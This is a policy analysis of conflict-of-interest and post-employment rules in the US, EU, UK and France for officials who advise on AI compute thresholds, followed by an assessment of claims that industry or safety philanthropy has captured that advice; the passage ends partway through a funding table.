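Few organisations need someone who can check a frontier model's training compute, so a specialist who leaves CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute will probably go to a laboratory or an outside evaluator. While still in government, she may slant her advice to please a company she hopes will hire her. After leaving, she may use inside knowledge and old friendships to win that company a better result than its rivals could get. American law keeps officials out of certain matters while they look for work, to prevent slanted advice, and limits how former officials may approach the government, to restrict the use of contacts.

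### Looking for a job while advising

The criminal ban on conflicting interests takes effect once an official is negotiating with a prospective employer. A civil regulation, section 2635.604 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies earlier. An official who is "seeking employment" with a company must stay out of any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect it. She is seeking employment once she sends the company a résumé or gives its recruiter any answer other than a refusal. Saying she would prefer to talk after the rule she is working on is finished is not a refusal.

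Suppose a government analyst drafting a compute threshold sends laboratory A an unsolicited résumé. She may keep working on the threshold, because the regulation exempts general matters until the company shows interest, but she may not work on a decision about A's own model. If a recruiter replies to suggest a call, she must stop work on the threshold too, until she or A ends the discussions. If A never replies, she may work on decisions about its model again after two months. Officials who file the public disclosure form must also tell their ethics office within three business days of starting negotiations.

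The duty to recuse depends on the official's own honesty, and obeying it is awkward. An official who drops a laboratory's file more or less reveals to her colleagues that she is applying there. In a unit that deals with a handful of laboratories, someone who applied to three of them would have almost no work left. The rule also doesn't cover an analyst who has contacted no laboratory but plans to apply as soon as her draft is done.

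### What section 207 forbids

After an adviser leaves government, the main law that applies is section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It limits former officials' communications with and appearances before the government on someone else's behalf, when made with the intent to influence a decision, but it doesn't stop them from taking a job at a laboratory.

The permanent ban covers any particular matter with specific parties in which a former adviser took part personally and substantially, and it lasts as long as the matter does. A two-year ban covers matters with specific parties that were pending under her official responsibility in her last year of service, even if she never worked on them.

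Senior officials face a further one-year ban on contacting their former department to seek official action on any matter, including a general rule. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Restrictions on Post-Government Employment* gives the usual pay test for seniority, which is 86.5% of the rate for Level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. In 2025 that was about $195,000, more than the basic pay on the ordinary civil-service scale. People on loan from private companies under one exchange programme count as senior whatever they earn, but special government employees who served fewer than 60 days in their last year don't. For cabinet members and a few others, the ban lasts two years and covers contact with top officials in every department. Congress extended this ban from one year to two in 2007 (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

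Violations carry the same criminal penalties as section 208, and the government can instead sue for up to $50,000 per violation or the amount the person earned from it, whichever is greater.

All these bans allow a former adviser to help her new employer behind the scenes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States* gives the example of an official who ran a research contract with a company and then joined it. She may write her new employer a paper on whom to contact at her old agency and what to say to them. She may not make those contacts herself, and even sitting silently in a meeting with the officials can count as an appearance if her presence is meant to influence them. A report she wrote also counts as a communication if she expects the agency to recognise it as hers.

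A former CAISI official may also lobby members of Congress and their staff at once, because they are not "employees of the United States" for this purpose. She may publish an opinion piece or speak at a large public conference. She may also contact her old agency solely to supply scientific or technical information, under procedures that the agency accepts. This last exception could cover many contacts about AI thresholds, because most disputes in that area are about how to count or measure something. An agency should therefore write procedures that let a former official explain a training log but not argue about what it proves.

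### Three people who join the same laboratory

In a hypothetical case, a federal rule imposes extra duties above 10^26 FLOP. A junior analyst drafted the threshold and a senior official signed the rule. An evaluator in a unit that reported to the senior official tested laboratory A's newest model to decide whether it exceeded the threshold. The senior official took no part in the test. All three leave the agency on 1 January 2027 and join A. The table shows when each may first contact the agency on A's behalf.

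| Leaver | To ask for a higher threshold for everyone | To argue that the tested model is below the line | To argue about A's next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior analyst | At once | At once | At once |
| Senior official | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028, or 2029 if the same testing agreement covers both models |
| Evaluator | At once | Not while the matter lasts | At once, unless the same testing agreement covers both models |

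Meanwhile, all three may lobby Congress and draft the arguments that their new colleagues present to the agency.

The last column depends on how the agency writes its contracts. Under the regulation, a contract is almost always a single matter, and extending it does not normally create a new one. If one agreement lets the agency test all A's models for five years, the evaluator cannot speak for A about any of them under that agreement. If the agency signs a new agreement for each model, the ban normally covers only the model she tested. An agency worried about losing evaluators to the companies they test would do better with one long agreement.

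The evaluator's ban would be the same if she joined laboratory B. She could not contact the agency on B's behalf about the test of laboratory A's model, but she could represent B about B's own model.

### A general rule has no parties

The analyst in the table knows the threshold better than anyone and has the fewest restrictions on discussing it. The permanent and two-year bans in section 207 cover only particular matters that involve specific parties. The section lists "rulemaking" as an example of a particular matter, but a rule that applies to everyone above a threshold has no specific parties.

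An example in the regulation closely resembles her case. A Food and Drug Administration official drafts a rule requiring approval before sale for one type of medical device, when only three or four manufacturers are making or developing it. After leaving, he may represent one of them on the final rule and on how it applies in any specific case, because the class of manufacturers is open-ended and others could enter the market. The class of AI developers above any fixed compute threshold is also open-ended, since their number is likely to grow. The Department of the Interior gives its own staff the same reading in a decision tree on the lifetime ban.

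In another example, an investigator finds a fraudulent accounting practice at one organisation that receives federal grants, and the agency then proposes a rule against the practice. The investigator may later represent a group of grant recipients who criticise the rule. Similarly, if tests of A's model led the agency to lower its threshold, the person who ran the tests could argue against the change on A's behalf.

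If a company sues over the threshold, the lawsuit has specific parties, so an analyst who helped the government defend the threshold may never represent the other side in that case. A rule that named particular companies, or that could only ever apply to a closed list of them, would probably also count as a matter with specific parties.

Defenders of this leniency usually argue, as they do for recruits from laboratories, that a stricter rule would waste expertise. General rules also go through public comment, so others can answer a former official who argues for a company. They are at a disadvantage, though, because the drafter of a threshold may know which alternative figure the agency nearly chose and which of its evidence it privately considered weak, and the public file would show neither.

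The two sets of rules also leave a gap. An analyst who owns $20,000 of unlisted shares in laboratory A must stay out of the revision or get a waiver. But one who owns no shares could finish the draft, apply to A the next day, resign, and within months ask her former colleagues to change the threshold without breaking any rule. Extending the one-year contact ban to anyone who drafted a threshold, whatever their pay, would close most of this gap without stopping anyone from taking a job at a laboratory.

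Congress has barred former officials who worked on a trade or treaty negotiation from using certain confidential information to aid or advise anyone about it, even in private, for a year after they leave government. An official who negotiated a compute threshold in a treaty could therefore face a limit on behind-the-scenes advice that would not apply to someone who wrote the same threshold into a domestic rule.

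### What Brussels and London can enforce

The EU reviews the new job itself, which the American bans do not cover. Under Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, former officials must tell their institution about any occupation, paid or unpaid, they plan to take up within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in the last three years and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution may forbid it or attach conditions. It must normally decide within 30 working days, and no reply counts as consent. The institution must in principle ban former senior officials from lobbying their former colleagues for 12 months on matters for which those officials were responsible.

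Article 16 applies whether or not a matter involves specific parties. If a Commission official drafted a delegated act to raise the 10^25 threshold and then accepted a job at a developer just above it, the Commission could bar her from working on that subject, even in internal meetings. It could do the same if she joined a group campaigning for a lower threshold.

These rules are hard to enforce because the Commission can't see what a former staff member does inside the company, and its strongest sanctions are disciplinary, such as withholding part of a pension, which means little to a 32-year-old engineer. In 2022 the European Ombudsman examined 100 of its decisions on such moves and urged the Commission to temporarily forbid jobs where it could not monitor the conditions it would otherwise impose. Article 16 does not apply to members of the Scientific Panel, who are not staff. Only its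 general duty of integrity and discretion applies to special advisers such as Snabe, so it does not require them to report a new job.

Britain also reviews the jobs people take after leaving government, but through a less formal process. According to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*, the Business Appointment Rules are meant to stop people from profiting from knowledge and contacts gained in government, and to avoid any perception of wrongdoing. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases until the government closed it on 13 October 2025. Under the official notice, *ACOBA's closure* (2025), ministers' applications now go to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards and officials' applications go to the Civil Service Commission.

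The change hardly affects AI specialists. The Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025) explains that the rules cover every grade but that departments handle the vast majority of applications. The Commission advises only on directors general and above, and on special advisers and diplomats of similar rank. So when a researcher at the AI Security Institute wants to join a laboratory, her own department normally decides, even though it depends on that laboratory's goodwill to test its models.

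A department can impose a waiting period, a ban on lobbying or a ban on using privileged information, and these conditions could cover a general threshold. The general principle for directors general and above is a two-year ban on lobbying the government. But breaking these conditions is not a crime, and the government has little power over someone who does so after leaving. Since the reform, it expects a former minister who seriously breaks the rules to repay their severance. The Civil Service Commission says it aims to let people move smoothly between sectors in an appropriate and transparent way, so its decisions seem unlikely to be stricter than ACOBA's.

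Of the three systems, only the American one allows prison for breaking its ordinary limits on leavers, but it also has the widest gap in its coverage of people who write thresholds. The EU and British rules would cover the analyst in the table, but they would rely heavily on her keeping her word.

### Who has left, and what they had worked on

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. She left on 5 February 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025), after the institute had signed agreements to test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. She joined Anthropic later that year and is its head of beneficial deployments. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* describes the job as working to ensure that AI benefits everyone.

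Kelly had some connection with a threshold, because an official told TIME that she had been involved from the beginning in developing President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That doesn't establish that she worked on the figure, and President Trump had revoked the order by the time she left. As director, she was responsible for managing and overseeing the institute, so section 207 probably bars her permanently from representing Anthropic to the government about its testing agreement, though her published role at Anthropic would seldom require her to do so.

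Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, left the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in August 2025. The Next Web (2026) reported that he would start at OpenAI on 6 July 2026, leading a new team called Strategic Futures under Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Ball told Axios that he would focus on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance (Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026)).

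The Action Plan was general policy and set no compute threshold for developers, so the permanent ban does not cover it. If Ball's pay made him a senior official, he could not have lobbied his former agency, which for this purpose is the whole Executive Office of the President, until August 2026, about a month after he started at OpenAI. In 2025 he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that frontier AI rules should apply to companies based on features such as their research spending, instead of to models based on their compute. He published that view before OpenAI hired him, so the job cannot have caused it. But OpenAI now employs someone who helped write federal AI policy and has developed an alternative to the compute threshold.

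In June 2026 Axios reported that Thomas Lind, head of policy and senior adviser to the National Cyber Director, planned to leave as well. Section 207 would apply to him in the same way as to Ball, wherever he went next.

The departure most relevant to thresholds came at the state level. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, co-led a 2025 study that informed California's SB 53. The study advised legislators to make sure thresholds could be updated and not to rely on compute alone. Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026, and the company made him its first chief global affairs officer in August, according to *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, a Reuters report published by Business Standard. His job includes managing relations with the US government.

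Section 207 does not apply to Cuéllar's work on the study, because he was advising a state. As far as the public record shows, his formal ties to Anthropic began after SB 53 became law. Anthropic is subject to the law and had endorsed the bill, so this is not a case of an adviser being rewarded for weakening a rule. His ties do give the company a persuasive interpreter of a law whose definitions California must now review every year.

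American law does not require anyone to publish the restrictions on a particular former government employee, so outsiders have to work them out from job titles, dates and pay. They also have to guess where advice ends and lobbying begins. Harrison Fields, who was White House deputy press secretary until August 2025, has worked for Anthropic as a consultant. According to The Daily Beast, he told reporters that he was not on its staff and did not lobby for it. That may be accurate, but section 207 would still allow him to advise the company on how to approach his former colleagues.

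Larger counts of officials who joined the AI industry are weak evidence about threshold advisers because they include people who worked on other subjects. The Revolving Door Project lists more than 100 former senior Biden officials who have joined the industry, 22 of them at OpenAI, and wants a future Democratic administration to keep such people out of high-level posts. Some had worked on defence, and two came from the office that subsidised chip manufacturing. The list shows that laboratories value government experience, but a ban based on it would apply equally to someone who managed subsidies and someone who wrote a compute rule.

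### Cédric O and Mistral

France has stricter rules for former ministers than the US or the UK. For three years after they leave office, an independent body, the High Authority for the Transparency of Public Life, must approve any private-sector work they take on. Cédric O was France's digital minister from 2019 until May 2022. In 2022 the authority opposed his appointment to the board of Atos, a French technology company. It let him work as a consultant on condition that he did not lobby former government colleagues or the departments he had run.

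In 2023 he became a co-founding adviser to Mistral, a new French developer of large models. The French press reported that December that he had paid about €176 for shares worth about €23 million. By then he had helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 business figures criticised the draft AI Act, and had warned publicly that the Act could kill Mistral. He was also on a committee that advised the French prime minister on generative AI.

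That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that Mistral makes, and proposed codes of conduct instead. The December compromise kept binding rules but applied the heavier ones only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Mistral's models at the time were probably below that threshold. The research group Epoch AI has since estimated that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

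Critics attributed France's position to O. The timing is consistent with that, but Mistral's chief executive was also lobbying, Germany had its own developer to protect, and President Macron had long wanted a French AI champion. Nobody has published evidence that O changed a minister's mind or had any part in choosing the 10^25 threshold. O has said that he kept to the High Authority's conditions.

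Even if he did, the case shows two problems. The conditions limited whom he could approach in private, but he could still press the same argument in newspapers, in an open letter and at EU level. The government he was not supposed to approach also appointed him to an advisory committee, where his stake in Mistral was a larger conflict than his old job. In the US, section 208 would have barred a special government employee with those shares from advising on a threshold unless he sold them or received a waiver. France had strict rules for ministers leaving office, but it also needed an effective rule on the shares he held when he returned as an adviser.

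### The case against long bans

A ban on contacting the government has little effect on a technical specialist, since laboratories hire her mainly to do research. A ban on working for laboratories could cost her more than the government paid her. Suppose she spends two years at the AI Security Institute on £145,000 a year, the top of its advertised range, and earns £290,000. If a laboratory would then pay her £300,000 a year and the best job outside the industry pays £100,000, a two-year employment ban costs her £400,000. She would be better off financially if she never joined the institute, and the people most willing to take the job would be those laboratories did not want to hire.

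Congress has accepted part of this argument. Section 207 lets the Office of Government Ethics waive the one-year ban for certain senior positions if the ban creates "undue hardship" in recruiting qualified people and a waiver would not create the potential for undue influence. The waiver covers the position, so a candidate can know about it before she applies.

Long bans also keep knowledge out of the companies that need it. A former evaluator who knows how to test models well can improve a developer's safety work and tell her new colleagues which shortcuts the government will notice. The same knowledge would help a company that wanted to pass tests without being safer, though less so as it goes out of date. Because new models come out every few months, her knowledge of testing methods will probably go out of date before her friendships with former colleagues fade.

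The argument is strongest against employment bans on junior staff and much weaker against contact bans. It is also weak for someone like a departing minister, whose value to a company lies largely in the people he knows. If a government wants to keep a few specialists away from laboratories for six months, it can keep paying their salaries, as banks and trading firms often do when staff leave for a competitor. For the researcher on £145,000, that would cost £72,500.

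## The claim that industry has captured the advice

Rules on shares, hiring and departures deal with one adviser at a time. Critics of the AI industry claim that companies have captured the whole supply of technical advice, and that screening individuals would therefore change little.

The strongest version of the claim does not assume that any adviser is dishonest. A few companies hold the training records that anyone studying the link between compute and danger would want. They employ many of the people who can interpret those records and fund the research of many others. Their lobbyists meet officials more often than anyone else's do. An adviser who depends on these companies for data and future work may come to see a high threshold as sensible, or may accept a way of counting compute that leaves out part of the training.

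Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused the harm. That standard is hard to meet for a threshold, because somebody would have to show that a better threshold was available and that companies were the reason the government didn't choose it. People also disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and someone who puts innovation first could regard raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP as an improvement.

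| Channel | How it could move advice on a threshold | What would show that it had |
|---|---|---|
| Money | An adviser with shares or fees gains from a higher line | Advisers with the tie recommend higher lines than similar advisers without it |
| Careers | An adviser avoids annoying a future employer | A recommendation softens after job talks begin |
| Control of information | Officials see only the data a company releases | Records that a company withheld would have supported a different line |
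| Research funding | Academics avoid questions that could cost them grants | Funded researchers avoid work on thresholds that similar unfunded ones do |
| Shared outlook | Officials treat industry assumptions as neutral | Officials adopt a company's figure or method without testing others |

Most evidence of capture would be in private emails and early drafts, so researchers have mostly studied whether channels for industry influence exist, which is much easier to establish.

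### Meetings, donations and jobs

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others who work on AI policy. They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and donations and gifts came up in four.

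Some interviewees thought the revolving door was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to become one when binding rules arrived, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, the former French minister who joined Mistral. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

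Companies also help pay for technical staff in Congress. A former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. Industry influence might explain this, or the staff might have known which proposals wouldn't work.

The paper also reports that industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023 and accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year. These figures show that companies have far more access than their critics do, but they don't show what the companies asked for or whether they got it.

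The researchers did not choose interviewees at random, and they invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models, so the counts reflect which channels seemed important to informed people outside those companies. Even so, most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. They spoke before David Sacks advised the president under ethics waivers and before the chair of Siemens became the Commission's AI envoy, so some might answer differently now.

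### What companies know and officials don't

Nine interviews mentioned companies' control of information, usually by withholding it. One example was GPT-4. OpenAI published less about it than about earlier models, and left out the training compute, the number a threshold adviser would need most. The former congressional staffer added that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else. One such technical question is whether reinforcement learning counts towards training compute.

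*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise depend on the people who have it, and those people work for companies with a stake in the advice they give.

Companies could also gain an advantage by flooding regulators with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by extracting the sources cited in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from companies. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. Companies were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, but 64% of their citations to their own research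 were to papers that had not been peer reviewed.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture regulators through information. That is a fair reading of their data, and it counts against one version of the claim. But the study couldn't observe private meetings, and a laboratory whose advantage lies in unpublished training records has no reason to fill its comments with citations.

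It also doesn't track what agencies did with the comments. In the earlier research it reviews, Yackee and others found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Love, who studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came without any change to the binding text.

It is well documented that companies hold information officials lack and sometimes keep it from the public. The claim that this has changed a threshold is an inference, and it is hard to check while the records remain private.

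### Company money in computer science departments

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) is the best-known count of academics' ties to technology companies. It used the published CVs of 267 research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to record any money they had received from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

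Of the 149 professors whose funding the researchers could establish, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award directly from one of these companies. When they also counted company-funded doctoral study and any past job, internship or consultancy, the figure rose to 125 out of 148 (84%). Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, it was 32 out of 33.

Many CVs did not include enough information to classify the professor's funding. The 52% would fall to 29% if none of the 118 professors with unknown funding had taken company money, and rise to 73% if all of them had. The true share for these four universities is in that range. It is weak evidence about other universities, because the researchers chose elite departments, which attract more of this money.

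Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, but they do not claim that technology companies intended to influence academics. Court cases forced tobacco companies to release their internal documents, and no similar documents were available for technology companies. The count also treats a summer internship 15 years ago the same as a current grant, so it is a good measure of how common ties are but a poor guide to which ones matter.

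The data are also from 2020, and few of the professors were likely to advise on compute. Those who do may well have closer ties to industry, since they often need a company's help to study the largest models. Still, the study did not record the professors' views on regulation, so it can't show that funded academics want higher thresholds than others.

In September 2024 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties used the study to argue for strict selection of members for the EU's Scientific Panel. Its letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), said that AI companies had captured academia and that conflicts of interest on the panel would be impossible to manage, so the Commission should avoid them altogether. It suggested moving conflicted experts to the Advisory Forum if there were too few experts without conflicts.

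The letter's two main claims are in some tension. If companies have captured academia, experts without ties should be scarce, yet the letter said that the Commission could easily find excellent, impartial experts among the academics it already funds. The letter's best argument is legal. Companies can go to court to overturn a decision if an expert behind it was not impartial, and the letter cited a pharmaceutical case from March 2024 in which such a challenge succeeded. An undisclosed grant from one laboratory could therefore help a rival escape its duties.

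### A shared way of seeing the problem

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel. Interviewees said that companies warn officials about losing a race with China, present safety and innovation as opposites, and publish their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for regulation. Status came up in seven interviews. One interviewee thought politicians adopt some executives' views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

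Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to measure such influence by analysing news coverage of major global AI events. They found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, most often attempts to shape the debate and evasion or contested interpretation of existing laws. The study is a useful catalogue of methods, but a news story about a company making an argument doesn't show that an official accepted it. Many of these instances would therefore count only as attempts at influence under Wei and colleagues' definition.

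The 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* is a more concrete example of a shared outlook on thresholds. It proposed rules for the most capable models and discussed training compute as a way to identify them. Two of its authors, Miles Brundage and Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI at the time. Brundage is now on the Scientific Panel, and Leung is at the UK's AI Security Institute.

Laboratory staff thus helped to make the case for compute as a measure, and two of them went on to advise or work for governments. Calling this capture would be a stretch, because they made the argument openly, with academic co-authors, and the rules they proposed would have applied to their own employer. A fair criticism is that people with this background may find it natural to use measures that laboratories already track, and may be slower to consider others.

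### Complaints about the EU's code of practice

The most detailed allegations in Europe concern the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. The Commission appointed 13 experts to draft it, starting in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants gave feedback in plenary sessions and workshops.

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of weakening the draft EU AI Code. According to Euronews, their report drew on interviews and lobbying papers and said the companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting. The groups said the Commission had given privileged access to companies including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged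 Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

The groups then turned to the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June that the groups would complain to the European Ombudsman that these firms had conflicts of interest. The groups also said that the Commission had not responded when they raised the matter, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The complaint matters because conflict-of-interest rules often miss such consultancies, which can affect a text by organising workshops and summarising feedback without giving any formal advice.

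Officials rejected the claim that industry pressure had watered down the code, Dawn reported when the final version came out in July. Settling the question would require comparing successive drafts with the companies' requests and the experts' reasons for each change. A draft that became milder after a lobbying paper objected to it suggests industry influence, but the experts may have found some of the objections correct.

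At least one passage of the final code favoured developers in a way that may conflict with the Act. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had complained to the Ombudsman about an exemption for developers that lack energy data. The Ombudsman later asked the Commission to clarify possible discrepancies between the code and the Act. The complaint does not establish who wanted the exemption.

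The code sets out what developers must do, including those whose models are above the 10^25 threshold, but it does not set the threshold. The Commission addressed which developers the rules cover in separate guidance. Even if the campaigners are right on every point, their complaints are therefore evidence about how demanding the duties above the threshold are, rather than about the threshold itself.

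Technical standards, which also spell out how companies should comply, raise the same concern. One of the EU researchers interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that industry has too many seats on the bodies that write them, and another suggested that some companies might be deliberately delaying the work. Companies can afford to send staff to years of committee meetings, but few charities or universities can.

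### The President's council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is the most visible group of industry advisers in the United States. President Trump named its first 13 members on 25 March 2026, with David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as co-chairs. The council may have up to 24 members, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026).

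Two of the 13 lead or own AI companies on a narrow count, and eight do on a broad one. Only Mark Zuckerberg of Meta runs a company that trains very large models, but Sergey Brin co-founded Google and remains a major shareholder in its parent company. The broad count adds five people who lead, or recently led, companies that supply AI developers with chips, servers or data centres: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell of Dell, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. It also includes Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies. The other five are two heads of nuclear energy companies, two technology entrepreneurs and a physicist, John Martinis.

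According to Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026), Martinis is the only university scientist among the council's first 13 members. In Trump's first term, eight of its 15 members came from universities and only two were chief executives. The order that created the current council calls for "diverse perspectives and expertise" (AERA, *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*, 2026), but it is hard to see much diversity in these appointments.

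This doesn't make the members advisers on AI thresholds. According to the White House announcement, the council focuses on the opportunities and challenges that new technologies present to American workers, and no federal compute threshold for developers has been in force since Trump revoked Biden's executive order. But in October 2026 a White House task force on AI decided to commission a report from the council on risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules.

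It did plan a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. Someone will have to decide which laboratories must take part, and a compute or revenue threshold is the obvious way to do it. If the task force asked the council where to set that threshold, Huang and Zuckerberg would probably need to recuse themselves or get waivers under section 208 because of their shares. This assumes they serve as special government employees, as members of such councils usually do.

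### How industry's defenders answer

One fair argument for involving industry is that some of the necessary data exists only inside the laboratories. Wei and colleagues themselves call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. But a government that needs a company's records doesn't have to take the company's advice on what they mean. In the EU, the Commission can demand the records itself and use the Scientific Panel's help in deciding what to ask. This works only if the government employs people who can interpret the replies.

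Another reply is that companies disagree and so keep one another in check. They do disagree. Huo (2026), in *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced systems, while Nvidia and Meta had argued against excessive regulation. A developer far above a threshold also has different interests from one just below it.

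However, rivals can check one another only if officials hear from both sides. The heads of Nvidia and Meta are on the President's council, but OpenAI's Sam Altman was left off, as Fortune (2026) noted. Nobody on the initial list came from Anthropic. Rivalry also doesn't help when all developers want the same thing, such as less outside checking of the compute they report.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers and the media, whose jobs AI threatens. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that safety rules themselves serve the largest companies, but only three of the interviewees in the 2024 study discussed that charge in terms of competition. Most interviewees were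 worried about weak rules or none at all, which the argument does not address.

Access also does not guarantee influence. In July 2025 the Commission said it would not delay enforcement of the AI Act at that time, despite pressure from companies, according to IAPP. The duties for general-purpose models took effect that August as planned. But the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems a year later, which makes the example less reassuring.

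Some companies have supported binding rules, as Anthropic did when it endorsed California's SB 53. One interviewee thought that some companies sincerely put public safety first. The former congressional staffer suspected that large companies want laws that match what they already do, so that rivals have to spend the same. Wei and colleagues report that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. Officials would need records of a company's private meetings to know whether its lobbyists supported the rules it endorsed in public.

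### Cases that involve a threshold

There is public evidence of industry pressure on a threshold. An EU researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the AI Act by getting its compute thresholds raised so that fewer models would count as advanced. The lobby group CCIA has openly asked for a higher EU threshold, as have France and Germany.

There is no documented case of a company's money, job offer, research grant or selective disclosure changing what an adviser recommended. The Cédric O affair comes closest, but no published evidence connects him to the choice of 10^25. The EU has so far kept that figure despite years of pressure to raise it, which is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim. A company that had captured the advice and wanted a higher threshold should have got one by now, unless it was content to wait for the current review.

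California may provide a better test when its Department of Technology makes its first recommendation on the definitions in SB 53. If the department publishes the input it received from industry and others, outsiders can check whose figures and counting rules it adopted and whether it explained why it rejected the alternatives.

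## The claim that safety philanthropy has captured the advice

Other critics blame philanthropy for the capture. They say a few donors who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI fund the think tanks, fellowships and testing organisations where governments find their experts, so a single outlook shapes the thresholds.

The main donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The critics' claim could hold even if the funder never tells anyone what to write, because it can pick people who already share its concerns and pay for their training and research. An official who consults three institutions about training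 compute can then hear the same view from each.

The strongest version of the claim concerns why a compute threshold exists at all. The threshold picks out the largest models, which makes sense if the main danger is a disaster caused by the most capable systems. It does nothing about a biased program that screens job applicants, which may take a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP to train. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made a similar complaint in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). She feared that attention to human extinction would steer Congress away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy.

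The EU's AI Act covers both, with duties for recruitment software and for the largest models. The two concerns compete more directly in Washington. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that people there sensed they would get "one shot" before Congress stopped paying attention.

### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so a few people's judgement determines much of what the field does.

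The table gives sums for six organisations whose work bears on thresholds. The figures come from Politico, Coefficient Giving, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), two of the donors' own grant pages (Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*), and Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings. Two other sources, Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* and *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, are third-party copies of the funder's grant entries.

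| Recipient | Work that bears on thresholds | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Policy research | $97 million, 2019 to 2021 |
| RAND, a large policy research institute | Policy research, including help with the 2023 executive order | About $31 million, 2023 to 2025 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Fellowships in Congress, agencies and think tanks | $11.8 million, 2022 to 2024 |
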